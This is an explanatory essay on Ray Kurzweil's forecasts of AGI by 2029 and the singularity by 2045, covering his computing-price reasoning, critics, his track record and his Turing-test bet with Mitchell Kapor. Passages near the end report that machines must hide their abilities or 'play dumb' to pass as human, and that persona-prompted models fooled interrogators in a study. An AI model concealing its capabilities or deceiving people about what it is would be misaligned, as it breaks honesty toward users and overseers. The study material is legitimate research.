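# Ray Kurzweil's 2024 reaffirmation of AGI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045

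## What did Kurzweil say in 2024, and had he said it before?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) since 1990. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A Fortune profile of 14 May 2007 dates his first breakthrough to 1974, when he wrote a program that could read printed text in any font. He followed it with a reading machine for blind people in 1976 and, later, an electronic keyboard that could pass for a piano. He has worked since 2012 at Google, where his title, according to his publisher Penguin, is Principal Researcher and AI Visionary.

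Kurzweil is known as a futurist largely for two forecasts. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he often calls human-level AI, by 2029. AGI means AI that matches people across all or nearly all mental tasks. He expects the singularity, his name for the point when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence about a millionfold, by 2045. In 2024, aged 76, he repeated both forecasts in a new book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and in a series of interviews around its release. His audience was more receptive than before because ChatGPT, released in 2022, had introduced the public to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

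Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the technological sense in 1993, as Honigmann (2024) recalls in a Spectator review of Kurzweil's new book. In that sense, accelerating technologies feed on one another until they run out of control. Kurzweil's version is gentler and includes people. In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether self-improving AI would set off a sudden explosion of capability. Kurzweil said no, growth would be exponential and would only come to look sudden. According to the transcript in LifeArchitect.ai's collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he added that machines able to outdo people in the 2030s would not yet amount to the singularity, which requires people to be able to do from within their own minds whatever AI can do. He uses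 the physicists' metaphor because nobody can say beforehand what a millionfold gain would be like.

### The statements of 2024

Steven Levy interviewed Kurzweil for Wired in the spring of 2024, and the magazine published the interview on 13 June as *If Ray Kurzweil Is Right (Again), You'll Meet His Immortal Soul in the Cloud*. The book came out on 25 June. On 4 July the New York Times ran an article by Cade Metz, *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I.*, which the NZ Herald reprinted. People often attach Metz's title to Levy's interview, which confuses a source for the 2029 forecast with an article mainly about 2045.

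Kurzweil told Levy that human-level AI was five years away, though matching the best human poets might take until 2032. That exception matters because he measures human-level AI against the best people in each field, not the average person. "Any human that can do anything, it'll be comparable to that and better," he told Diamandis that October. On a strict reading, a system that cannot write great poetry in 2029 would not meet his definition, and his forecast would become 2032.

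He also told Levy that he expected fast links between brains and computers by the 2030s, and described the singularity as people becoming superhuman by thinking together with AI.

Levy remarked that the 2029 date, once bold, now seemed conventional. The day after Wired published, Ira Flatow asked Kurzweil on the radio programme Science Friday whether AGI might arrive earlier. Kurzweil answered that most people now expected it sooner and that Elon Musk gave it two years. "So I'm saying five years," he said. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was starting to look conservative. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* summarises another conversation with Diamandis, in which Kurzweil explained why he had not adopted Musk's date of 2026. He thought there would be plenty of things reminiscent of AGI by then, but that people would not be convinced. By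 that reasoning, 2029 is closer to the year when people accept that AGI has arrived than to the year when the first such system appears.

The book is the main source for Kurzweil's 2045 forecast. "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045," he writes, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. In his own summary of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, the gain is a millionfold. In Penguin's description, AI passes human level by the end of this decade, becomes "superintelligent" in the 2030s, and connects directly to human brains by 2045. In interviews, however, Kurzweil says he expects the connection in the 2030s and a gain of that size by 2045.

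Metz met him at a hotel in Boston, where Kurzweil held up a chart of the computing power that a dollar could buy over 85 years and said that its rising line put the singularity only about 20 years off. Much of Metz's article concerns whether Kurzweil, who would be 97, will live to see it. His answer is longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year of life expectancy for each year that passes. "By the early 2030s, we won't die because of ageing," he told Metz, and anyone who gets that far can probably reach 2045 as well. In the book he puts escape velocity at 2030, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). In a speech in Barcelona in March 2025 he said around 2032, but he again gave 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the singularity.

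### Where the two dates come from

Kurzweil's first book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), did not give either date in its current form. The New Republic calls the book's claims tepid compared with his later ones. Sources disagree about its best-remembered prediction, which concerned chess. Fortune says Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998, a year later than it did, while The New Republic gives 1997 as the predicted year and 1998 as the actual one.

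Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where he predicted that an AI would pass a basic version of the Turing test by that year. In a Turing test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if they cannot reliably tell which it is. He added the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Honigmann credits the 2005 book with both dates, which is fair if it means the exact pair of forecasts Kurzweil repeated in 2024, human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

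Kurzweil takes some pride in not having changed his prediction. "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029," he told Diamandis in the conversation that TeamDay summarises. But the 2007 Fortune profile reports twice that he expected computers to surpass human intelligence by 2027. Different definitions can't explain the conflict, because computers would have to match human intelligence before surpassing it.

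Still, the 2027 figure is weak evidence that Kurzweil changed his mind. Both times it appears in the writer's paraphrase, not in a quotation. The same profile includes the prediction that computers will become conscious "in about 20 years", so someone may have added 20 to 2007 and turned a round number into a date. It also mentions Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which has a 2029 deadline. It is more likely that a reporter rounded the figure than that Kurzweil moved his forecast two years from the date he had bet money on and then moved it back. Fortune gave the 2045 date in 2007 just as Kurzweil gives it now.

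Kurzweil's date for the singularity has changed less than his description of it. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006), an April press release for a conference, he described it as a future period when technology changes so fast that human life is "irreversibly transformed". A year later Fortune reported it as the moment when "strictly biological" humans can no longer comprehend the pace of change. By 2024 he was defining it as humans merging with AI and becoming a million times more intelligent. Merging had always been part of the idea (he told Fortune it was "the next stage in our evolution"), so this is a change of emphasis. It still affects what would count as a correct prediction, because technology might well become too fast for anyone to follow by 2045 without anyone having become a million times more intelligent.

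### The conference at Stanford

Kurzweil nearly always tells the same story about how people first received the 2029 date. Stanford University called a conference to examine the forecast, and the experts there agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. The details vary. He told Levy that the conference followed his 1999 forecast. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he placed it in 1999 itself and described a poll in which the average answer was 100 years and a fifth of respondents said never. He told BBC Science Focus that 1,000 people attended. In Barcelona he said that the conference took place in 2000 with several hundred AI experts, that about 80% of them thought AGI achievable, and that "I was the only person" who expected it by 2029. In January 2026 he tied the conference to his 2005 book instead.

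The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised a free public symposium at Stanford, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", for the afternoon of 1 April 2000. Doug Engelbart (2000), the computing pioneer, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list under the heading *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The stated occasion was the publication of two books in 1999, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men were main speakers, along with Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Kevin Kelly of Wired, who sat on the panel, also dates the event to April 2000 in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* This date confirms the order of events that Kurzweil gave Levy.

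The hundred-year consensus is harder to find. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a long account written by an audience member four days afterwards, covers each speaker in turn and puts the crowd at 700 to 800, but it mentions no poll and no estimate of a century. The writer could easily have missed an informal show of hands, being more interested in the quarrel between Joy, who feared what self-replicating machines might do, and nearly everyone else. But the account undercuts the idea of a jury of experts. The symposium was open to anyone, and Hofstadter told the room that he had stacked the deck by inviting people who already took machine minds seriously. Kurzweil can hardly have been the only enthusiast, since Moravec, by the attendee's description, talked as if all the promises of robotics were just around the corner. Holland seems to have been more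 cautious, waiting for a breakthrough in a field that had stalled.

The hundred years may echo the meeting's title, which set the horizon at 2100. The 2026 version of the story may similarly come from a different meeting, the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil was a founder of the summit, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, and he gave the keynote when it opened at Stanford in May 2006, shortly after his 2005 book. Both explanations are guesses. Until a record of the poll turns up, Kurzweil's memory is the only source for the figure.

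There is better evidence that experts did not believe him. Kurzweil repeated his forecasts in 2006, when AI researchers met in Boston to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary. "There were polite snickers," Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Metz. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, also once dismissed the forecast, but he told Metz that it "no longer looks so silly". TIME's 2024 profile of Kurzweil lists Yoshua Bengio, another leading neural network researcher, among those who expected a much longer wait and then changed their minds.

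### What reviewers made of the book

Most of the praise was for Kurzweil's forecasts about computing. The New Republic's reviewer, who does not admire his politics, grants that many of his long-range claims about computing power have "landed on dimes". Kurzweil now considers his Turing test forecast, which many thought preposterous in 1999, too cautious. He writes that an AI must play dumb to seem convincingly human.

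The same reviewer calls the chapters on economic and social disruption the weakest in the book. In them, Kurzweil relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that life has been getting better on most measures and will continue to. He treats half a century of rising inequality and stagnant wages as a "misleading" perception because it leaves out the value people get from things like social media. He says gig work gives people flexibility and leisure, and working into old age can be a source of purpose. The reviewer concludes, "The Singularity will absolve us; meantime, let them eat TikTok." This criticism applies even if Kurzweil's dates are right, because there would still be two decades of upheaval between 2024 and the singularity, and he offers little to people who lose their livelihoods during that time.

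Kurzweil gives political power even less attention. The New Republic's reviewer finds that he shows hardly any suspicion in the book that the states and companies funding this technology might use it to entrench themselves. For example, Kurzweil regrets that Meta stopped researching how to tell from brain signals which words a person is thinking, a technology the reviewer sees as a tool of social control. When the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed him in March 2024 about surveillance by governments and technology companies, Kurzweil muttered something about imperfections in how phones are made, according to the reviewer.

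Kurzweil had also discussed with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate who died in March 2024, whether the transition would be violent, and the exchange came up in Kurzweil's conversation with Levy. He explains his optimism in the book, where he argues that with very cheap energy and capable robots, fighting over most goods will look as silly as "fighting over a PDF seems today". This addresses only conflict over scarce goods. People also fight over status and power, and cheap energy does nothing about either. The argument also describes conditions after the transition and doesn't address whether there would be violence during it.

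Metz found critics of the forecasts themselves. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, objected that people who expect AI to solve every problem are not looking at the causes. Metz observed that Kurzweil struggles to explain how a mind would merge with a machine. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, criticized the chart that Kurzweil had held up in Boston, saying that simple lines showing decades of growth do not always continue as people expect.

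## How does he get from computer prices to 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil derives both dates from the price of computing. He gets 2029 by plotting how many calculations per second a dollar has bought since 1939, extending the line until an affordable machine matches a human brain, and adding some years for software. For 2045, he extends the line further, until machines exceed brains by an enormous factor. The first derivation has held up better than the second, though partly because he changed one of its inputs.

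### The law and the chart

Kurzweil starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Engineers use today's chips to design better chips, for instance. When a technology reaches its physical limits, he expects another to take over. He sees Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, as one part of a longer trend.

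Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. The chart begins in 1939 with the Z2, a relay machine built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, and ends in 2023 with a Google AI chip, according to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025). Each step up the vertical scale is a tenfold gain, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In his summary for Next Big Idea Club, he says a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second at the start and buys half a trillion now, a 75-quadrillion-fold gain in 85 years. That is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months. In the book he gives the current pace as one every 16 months, which is consistent with his figure there that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005.

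The line on the chart is not quite straight, though Kurzweil told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line." A programmer who reviewed the book on a personal blog, in *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), fitted a line to the chart and got a doubling every 18.4 months, but he also found a flat stretch from 1978 to 1988 that took another five or six years to make up. He points out that "calculation" is an ambiguous unit, too. The figures from before 1970 are estimates from a different measure of speed, and the last two points are for chips that Google leases but does not sell, so their prices are estimates. On the radio Kurzweil gave the latest figure as 135 billion, not half a trillion, which would make the total gain 19 quadrillion. Over 85 years none of this matters much (the lower figure removes about two doublings out of 56), but a flat decade matters a great deal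 when forecasting a specific year.

The wider law is more doubtful than the chart. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes him for cherry-picking technologies that fit and leaving out the many that don't. The last switch in technology on his chart is also an old one, from separate transistors to integrated circuits. In 2005 he expected carbon nanotubes to come next, according to a reader who defended him in an online discussion that year, but the chart still ends with integrated circuits. Price-performance has kept rising without a new technology, which is good for the forecast, but nobody has yet seen the next switch, which he relies on for the decades ahead.

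### From the chart to 2029

To turn a price trend into a date for AI, Kurzweil needs an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In *The Singularity*, an early Edge talk, he put it at 20 million billion calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. In his 2005 book he used 10¹⁶, or ten million billion. A review of that book on the website Fourmilab says he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's speed around 2020 and a machine to pass the Turing test around 2030.

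Kurzweil allowed about ten extra years for software. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, quotes him as calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scanner resolution was doubling every year and databases of brain scans were doubling in size, so he thought a working understanding of the brain would arrive by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware. This omission is serious because the software allowance moves the date from 2020 to 2029.

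Kurzweil's hardware forecast was wrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that, by his own data, $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, roughly a hundredth of what he had projected in 2005. But *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that his 2024 book puts the brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, also a hundredth of his old estimate, so the two changes cancel out. On the 2005 estimate, $1,000 of computing will probably not match the brain until the early 2030s, while on the 2024 estimate it had done so by 2023. There is no sign that he lowered the estimate to save the date, and he may have come to think the old one was too high. Still, the forecast is less impressive because it survived only with a hundredfold change to one of its inputs.

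On Science Friday, he said he had estimated that matching what people can do would take "about a trillion calculations per second", and that computers would reach this in 2029. That is a hundredth of the 10¹⁴ estimate for the brain in the book he was promoting. The figure makes more sense if he meant a trillion per dollar, since he had just been describing a chart in those units. Three doublings from 135 billion per dollar in 2023 would reach a trillion by about 2028, and $100 would then buy the book's 10¹⁴.

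Independent estimates don't settle which figure is right. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. Kurzweil's two published figures fall on either side of 10¹⁵. Kurzweil argues that if 10¹⁴ is too low, enough computing power for a more detailed simulation will follow soon afterwards. At one doubling every 18 months, each factor of 100 by which the estimate is too low adds about ten years.

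By Kurzweil's own figures, hardware is no longer the constraint on human-level AI. He writes that a Google cloud system could carry out 26 billion billion operations per second in 2023. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is the computing power of 260,000 brains, available to rent in a year when nobody had human-level AI.

### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil's original calculation for 2045 compared computers with all of humanity. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, he multiplied 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ for all living human brains. He then assumed that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, ten times what it spent in 2005, and that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Each year's new computers would then have about as much computing power as all human brains combined.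 He did not call this the singularity, because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He projected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's new computers would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, which he thought would be a singularity.

According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil never explains why he chose a multiple of a billion rather than a million or a trillion. AI Impacts doesn't see why adding a whole human race's worth of computing every year in the 2030s wouldn't be disruptive. The multiple might mark a point by which something dramatic should have happened, but that would make 2045 an upper bound rather than a best guess.

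A bigger problem is how fast the calculation needs computing to improve. For the calculations per second that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, they must double 30 times, or once every five or six months. Kurzweil could project this in 2005 because he thought the rate of growth was itself growing. He had some support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* also studied growth faster than exponential, though it questioned whether such trends could last. But the trend he now shows is a steady doubling every 16 to 18 months. If it continues at 18 months, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2080.

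In the 2024 book, Kurzweil still cites the long-term trends he described in 2005 as the reason for 2045, but he also has another reason for the gap after 2029. The lawyer Ralph Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, attributes those sixteen years to the definition of the singularity, which now requires a link between the human neocortex and the cloud, and therefore new technology inside the brain. In a dialogue at the end of the book, Kurzweil concedes that the US Food and Drug Administration could slow such devices down, and says this is why he put the singularity in the 2040s. This is a sensible reason to expect a delay, but it isn't a calculation and would fit 2040 or 2055 as well as 2045.

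### Can the trend deliver a millionfold gain?

Kurzweil's figure for 2024 is half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. The following projections from that figure are not his. If it doubles every 18 months, it will double 14 times in the 21 years to 2045, a gain of about 16,000 times. A millionfold gain requires 20 doublings, which would take until 2054.

However, he compares the computers of 2045 with the brain, not with the computers of 2024. In the book he speaks of "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". At the 2024 estimate of half a trillion per dollar, one brain's worth of computing already costs only $200. What a million brains' worth would cost in 2045 depends heavily on the doubling time.

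| Doubling time | Doublings, 2024–2045 | Gain per dollar | Cost of a million brains' worth in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21 | 2.1 million | $95 |
| 16 months | 15.75 | 55,000 | $3,600 |
| 18 months | 14 | 16,000 | $12,000 |
| 24 months | 10.5 | 1,400 | $140,000 |
| 36 months | 7 | 128 | $1.6 million |

At his historical pace the forecast is affordable, at least for hardware. It would take $12,000, compared with the $200 that buys one brain's worth of computing today. Spending about sixty times as much, or an equivalent gain in software, would therefore make up for what improvements in chips don't provide. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, every cost in the table rises a hundredfold. The table includes a 12-month row because Kurzweil told Science Friday that the cloud gets "twice as fast every year for the same money". That is faster than the pace in his own chart,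 but it would produce a millionfold gain almost exactly by 2045, so it may be the source of his millionfold figure.

Other people measure slower progress. In 2008 the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that price-performance rose tenfold every 5.6 years on one measure and every 7.7 years on another, according to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*. That means it doubled every 20 or 28 months. More recent analyses give doubling times of two to three years, according to *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author thinks these analyses are poor guides to the future, because a consumer graphics chip from 2023 still falls on Kurzweil's century-long trend. Part of the disagreement may be over how to count less precise arithmetic, which gives AI chips much of their speed. A chart that treats all calculations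 alike will show faster growth than one that holds precision fixed. The slower rates hardly affect the 2029 date, since the hardware already exists on Kurzweil's current estimate. But at those rates, the computing power that he expects to be a large household purchase in 2045 would be something only institutions or the very rich could afford.

All of this assumes that a million times the computing makes a person a million times more intelligent, and Kurzweil offers no measure of intelligence to check this. He is also inconsistent about the size of the gain. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him promising a billionfold gain by 2045, which would take 30 doublings, or 45 years at the historical pace.

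### Do language models vindicate him?

In the epilogue of his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that reverse-engineering the brain would let people run its algorithms on enormously powerful computers. LLMs such as ChatGPT learn from text instead. Their design is loosely inspired by neurons, but their developers did not wait for neuroscientists to work out how a brain handles language.

In the 2024 book, he bases his defence on hardware. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, told him in 1964 that networks with many layers could overcome the limits of single-layer networks. Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea, and for decades such networks needed more computing power and data than were available. By Kurzweil's calculation, the price-performance of computing improved 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, and the idea began to work. This supports a weaker version of his argument,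 in which cheap enough computing lets researchers find the software, even if not by the route he expected.

The Stanford statistician David Donoho gives a different explanation in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He credits researchers' habits of sharing data, sharing code and competing on public challenges, which let good ideas spread within days. He suspects that other methods would have improved just as much if companies had put the same billions into them. Donoho doesn't deny that computing power mattered, and says the world has perhaps 10,000 times more of it than when smartphones appeared. But on his account, no one could have predicted from a price chart alone when AI would take off.

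The billions invested in AI also pose a problem for Kurzweil's method. His chart shows how much computing power a fixed sum buys, but AI companies have increased their spending. They have bought many more chips as well as better ones, so they reached each level of computing power sooner than the price trend alone would have allowed. If budgets stop growing, hardware progress will slow to the pace of the chart. The 2029 forecast may well come true, but rising investment will be a big part of the reason.

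### Quiggin's objection

The Australian economist John Quiggin accepted the price trend and asked how it would affect the economy. He posted his argument in September 2005 as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, expanded it a week later in *Singularity draft review*, and republished it in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thought it was relevant to the current debate about AI and growth.

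If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper over twenty years, people might go on using computers for much the same things, at almost no cost. Computing would then shrink to a negligible share of the economy, and growth would depend on everything else, which Quiggin thought was slowing down. Alternatively, digital technology might take over more and more activities, and each would start to improve at the pace of computing. He gives communications as an example, where productivity growth jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990.

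Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to a fall in price. If a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by more than 1%, computing's share of spending grows, and if the rise is less than 1%, the share shrinks. Only an elasticity very close to one keeps the economy at its familiar growth of about 3% a year, which is why Quiggin calls it a knife-edge. In 2005 he put the elasticity a bit above one. He suggested it might stay there because many problems are like weather forecasting, where each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing needed for the last. He was unconvinced by the singularity but would not rule out a period of extraordinary growth.

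A reader called vinc replied to the first version that the elasticity had to be above one, because computing had spread from a couple of government machines in the 1940s to everyone's phone and car. AI strengthens that argument. Earlier software mostly helped workers, but AI can do some of their work itself, and labour is a far larger market than photography or music. If AI can do most jobs, people have a reason to buy vastly more computation as it gets cheaper.

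So far the productivity figures favour Quiggin. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity grew 36% between 1990 and 2004 but only 18% between 2005 and 2019, even as computers spread. Computing can therefore get thousands of times cheaper without speeding up the whole economy, though the figures end before LLMs and can't show what happens when software replaces labour on a large scale. Quiggin's objection does little to weaken the 2029 forecast, which is about what AI can do. It matters more for 2045, because Kurzweil expects cheap computing to transform medicine, manufacturing and human bodies by then.

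### How his earlier predictions turned out

In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions and scored himself 86% correct, a figure that his business partner Peter Diamandis repeats in the newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. The 86% combines 115 predictions he judged entirely correct with 12 essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised two outside assessments of the 1999 book's predictions with volunteers from LessWrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports the results. In late 2012 the volunteers judged 172 predictions for 2009 and found 42% true and 46% false, with the rest too vague to classify. In 2020 they judged 105 predictions for 2019 and found 24% true and 67% false.

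The scores differ mainly because of who was marking and how generously. Kurzweil knew what he had meant by each prediction and could give himself credit for a near miss, while the volunteers had only his words. One prediction for 2009 was that hard drives and other spinning disks would be "on their way out". A marker could call that true based on the first laptops without them, or false based on what most people were buying. Kurzweil also drew his predictions from more than one book, while Armstrong's volunteers kept to the one from 1999.

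Kurzweil's score fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for predictions twenty years ahead. The fall is more informative than either score because the same outside group judged both sets, which came from the same book. Many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so his usual mistake was to expect things too early. He first published his forecasts for human-level AI and the singularity even further ahead, at 30 and 40 years.

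## Is human-level AI by 2029 still a bold forecast?

In 2006 AI researchers snickered at Kurzweil's forecast. As of the end of 2026, some well-known forecasters think 2029 is too late a date, while the typical expert on one outside panel puts a similar milestone around 2050. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and what would count as human-level. Kurzweil has used two tests: passing for a person in conversation and matching experts at their work. Machines have come much closer to passing the first.

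### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

The most precise version of the forecast is the $20,000 bet Kurzweil made with Mitchell Kapor in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, suggested five minutes of questioning but left much else open, including how expert the judges should be, so the bet needed its own rules. Kurzweil published them in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002).

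Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they choose together, or stand-ins for them, run the test as a committee. They pick three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews in one trial. A full session has at least three trials. All four candidates try to seem human, and all may invent a life story.

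The computer then has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils. Here is an invented example.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
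| Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The computer's median is higher than those of Foils 2 and 3, so it meets the second condition. But if Judge C had swapped the computer and Foil 2, the computer's median would have fallen to 2 and Foil 2's would have risen to 3. The computer would then have failed, even if Judges A and B had both still called it human.

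A perfect imitator could fail the same way through bad luck. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart, their rankings would be random, and the computer would meet the second condition only somewhat more than half the time. The published rules don't specify how many of the trials the computer has to pass, so the committee would have to decide, and its decision could settle the bet.

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued against what he understood to be Kurzweil's plan, a machine that learned by reading. He thought reading would never be enough, because people learn mainly by experience, from having bodies and feelings, and never write most of that knowledge down. He therefore thought a smart judge could expose the machine just by asking about being human. Kurzweil answered in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002) that machines would have bodies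 too, real or virtual, and could learn by dealing with people directly. He granted that a computer would have a harder job than the human contestants, because a made-up life is harder to defend than a real one. He concluded that an AI would have to surpass human intelligence to pass for human.

The bet was still open in October 2025. Kurzweil or another committee member can call for an early session but has to find the money for it. The final session takes place in 2029.

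### Can people still tell?

Machines already pass an easier version of the test. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, released a study that they later extended and published as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In each game an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would have mistaken the machine for the person half the time.

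The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same persona, 56% of the time. Without the persona, when the models were told little more than to convince the interrogator, the rates were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. The rate was 23% for ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that the researchers included to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

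In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interprets the persona effect to mean that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. This is a limit on their intelligence, but it would hardly matter in the wager, because the rules don't prohibit giving the computer a persona.

Jones and Bergen also sorted the interrogators' questions by type and found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the machine. They suggest that the models' training text is full of descriptions of what it is like to fall in love or feel the wind. The models seem to have learned much more about being human from text than Kapor expected, or at least enough to get through a short conversation.

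The wager is a harder test, mainly because its interviews are 24 times as long. Jones and Bergen partly addressed this with a second experiment in which every game lasted 15 minutes. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games. Llama 3.1, the only modern model in both experiments, won 56%, down from 65% among Prolific participants in the shorter games. The drop is small enough to be due to chance. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, to future work.

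The choice of judges may matter as much as the time. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation with an ordinary person and aggressive probing by an expert. Jones and Bergen's games were mostly friendly. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of them and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The few who typed nonsense or ordered the machine to ignore its instructions were right most often. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such results show only that AI can be optimized for a very simple version of the test, in which people don't do well either. Kapor has a say in choosing the wager's judges, and he probably won't want people who will make small talk.

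Even so, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win this bet. On the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), they put his chances at 26% in May 2020, 80% in October 2024 and 85% in October 2025, by which time 525 people had made forecasts. A smaller group on the site was more cautious about a related question, when an AI would first pass a long Turing test with well-informed, adversarial judges. Their median answer was May 2029, less than eight months before Kurzweil's deadline.

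### A machine that has to play dumb

In 2025 Kurzweil discussed the bet on the podcast Intelligent Machines, where he described AGI by 2029 as the same prediction as passing the Turing test (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript*, 2025). But he also explained why a machine might reach AGI and still fail the test. A friend of his had spent four days comparing two books, and a language model then did the job in 40 seconds, better in her opinion. A judge who saw a candidate do that would know at once that it was a computer, so a machine has to hide such abilities to pass.

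Jones and Bergen's results support him. Interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most likely to be right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet with a machine that imitates people well but can't do most people's jobs, or lose it to Kapor when machines outdo people at nearly everything but can't pass as human for two hours. In the podcast interview, Kurzweil said machines still had to get better at keeping a consistent personality. That matters much more in a two-hour interview than in most jobs.

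### From conversation to expertise

Kurzweil's other test is much harder. TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a write-up of the same interview, gives his definition of AGI as a machine that matches "what an expert in every field can do" and covers all the fields at once. No person can do that. In 1999 he forecast a machine that could pass a basic Turing test, and he now forecasts one that matches the best specialists everywhere, still by 2029. He deserves some credit for making the test harder, since forecasters under pressure usually make their definitions easier. But he is now defending a somewhat different prediction from the one people once laughed at, and a machine that passed a basic Turing test would not prove it right.

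Kurzweil expects a period of argument before 2029. In the 2025 interview he said he had always expected about five years in which some people would claim that machines had passed the Turing test and others would not believe it, and that those years had begun. By early 2026 he was describing AGI in much the same way, telling Diamandis in a conversation summarised by TeamDay that people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, and "by 2029, I think everyone will accept it." Physical work was one of the gaps in AI's abilities, but he expected robots that could wash dishes and clean up to start working in 2026 or 2027.

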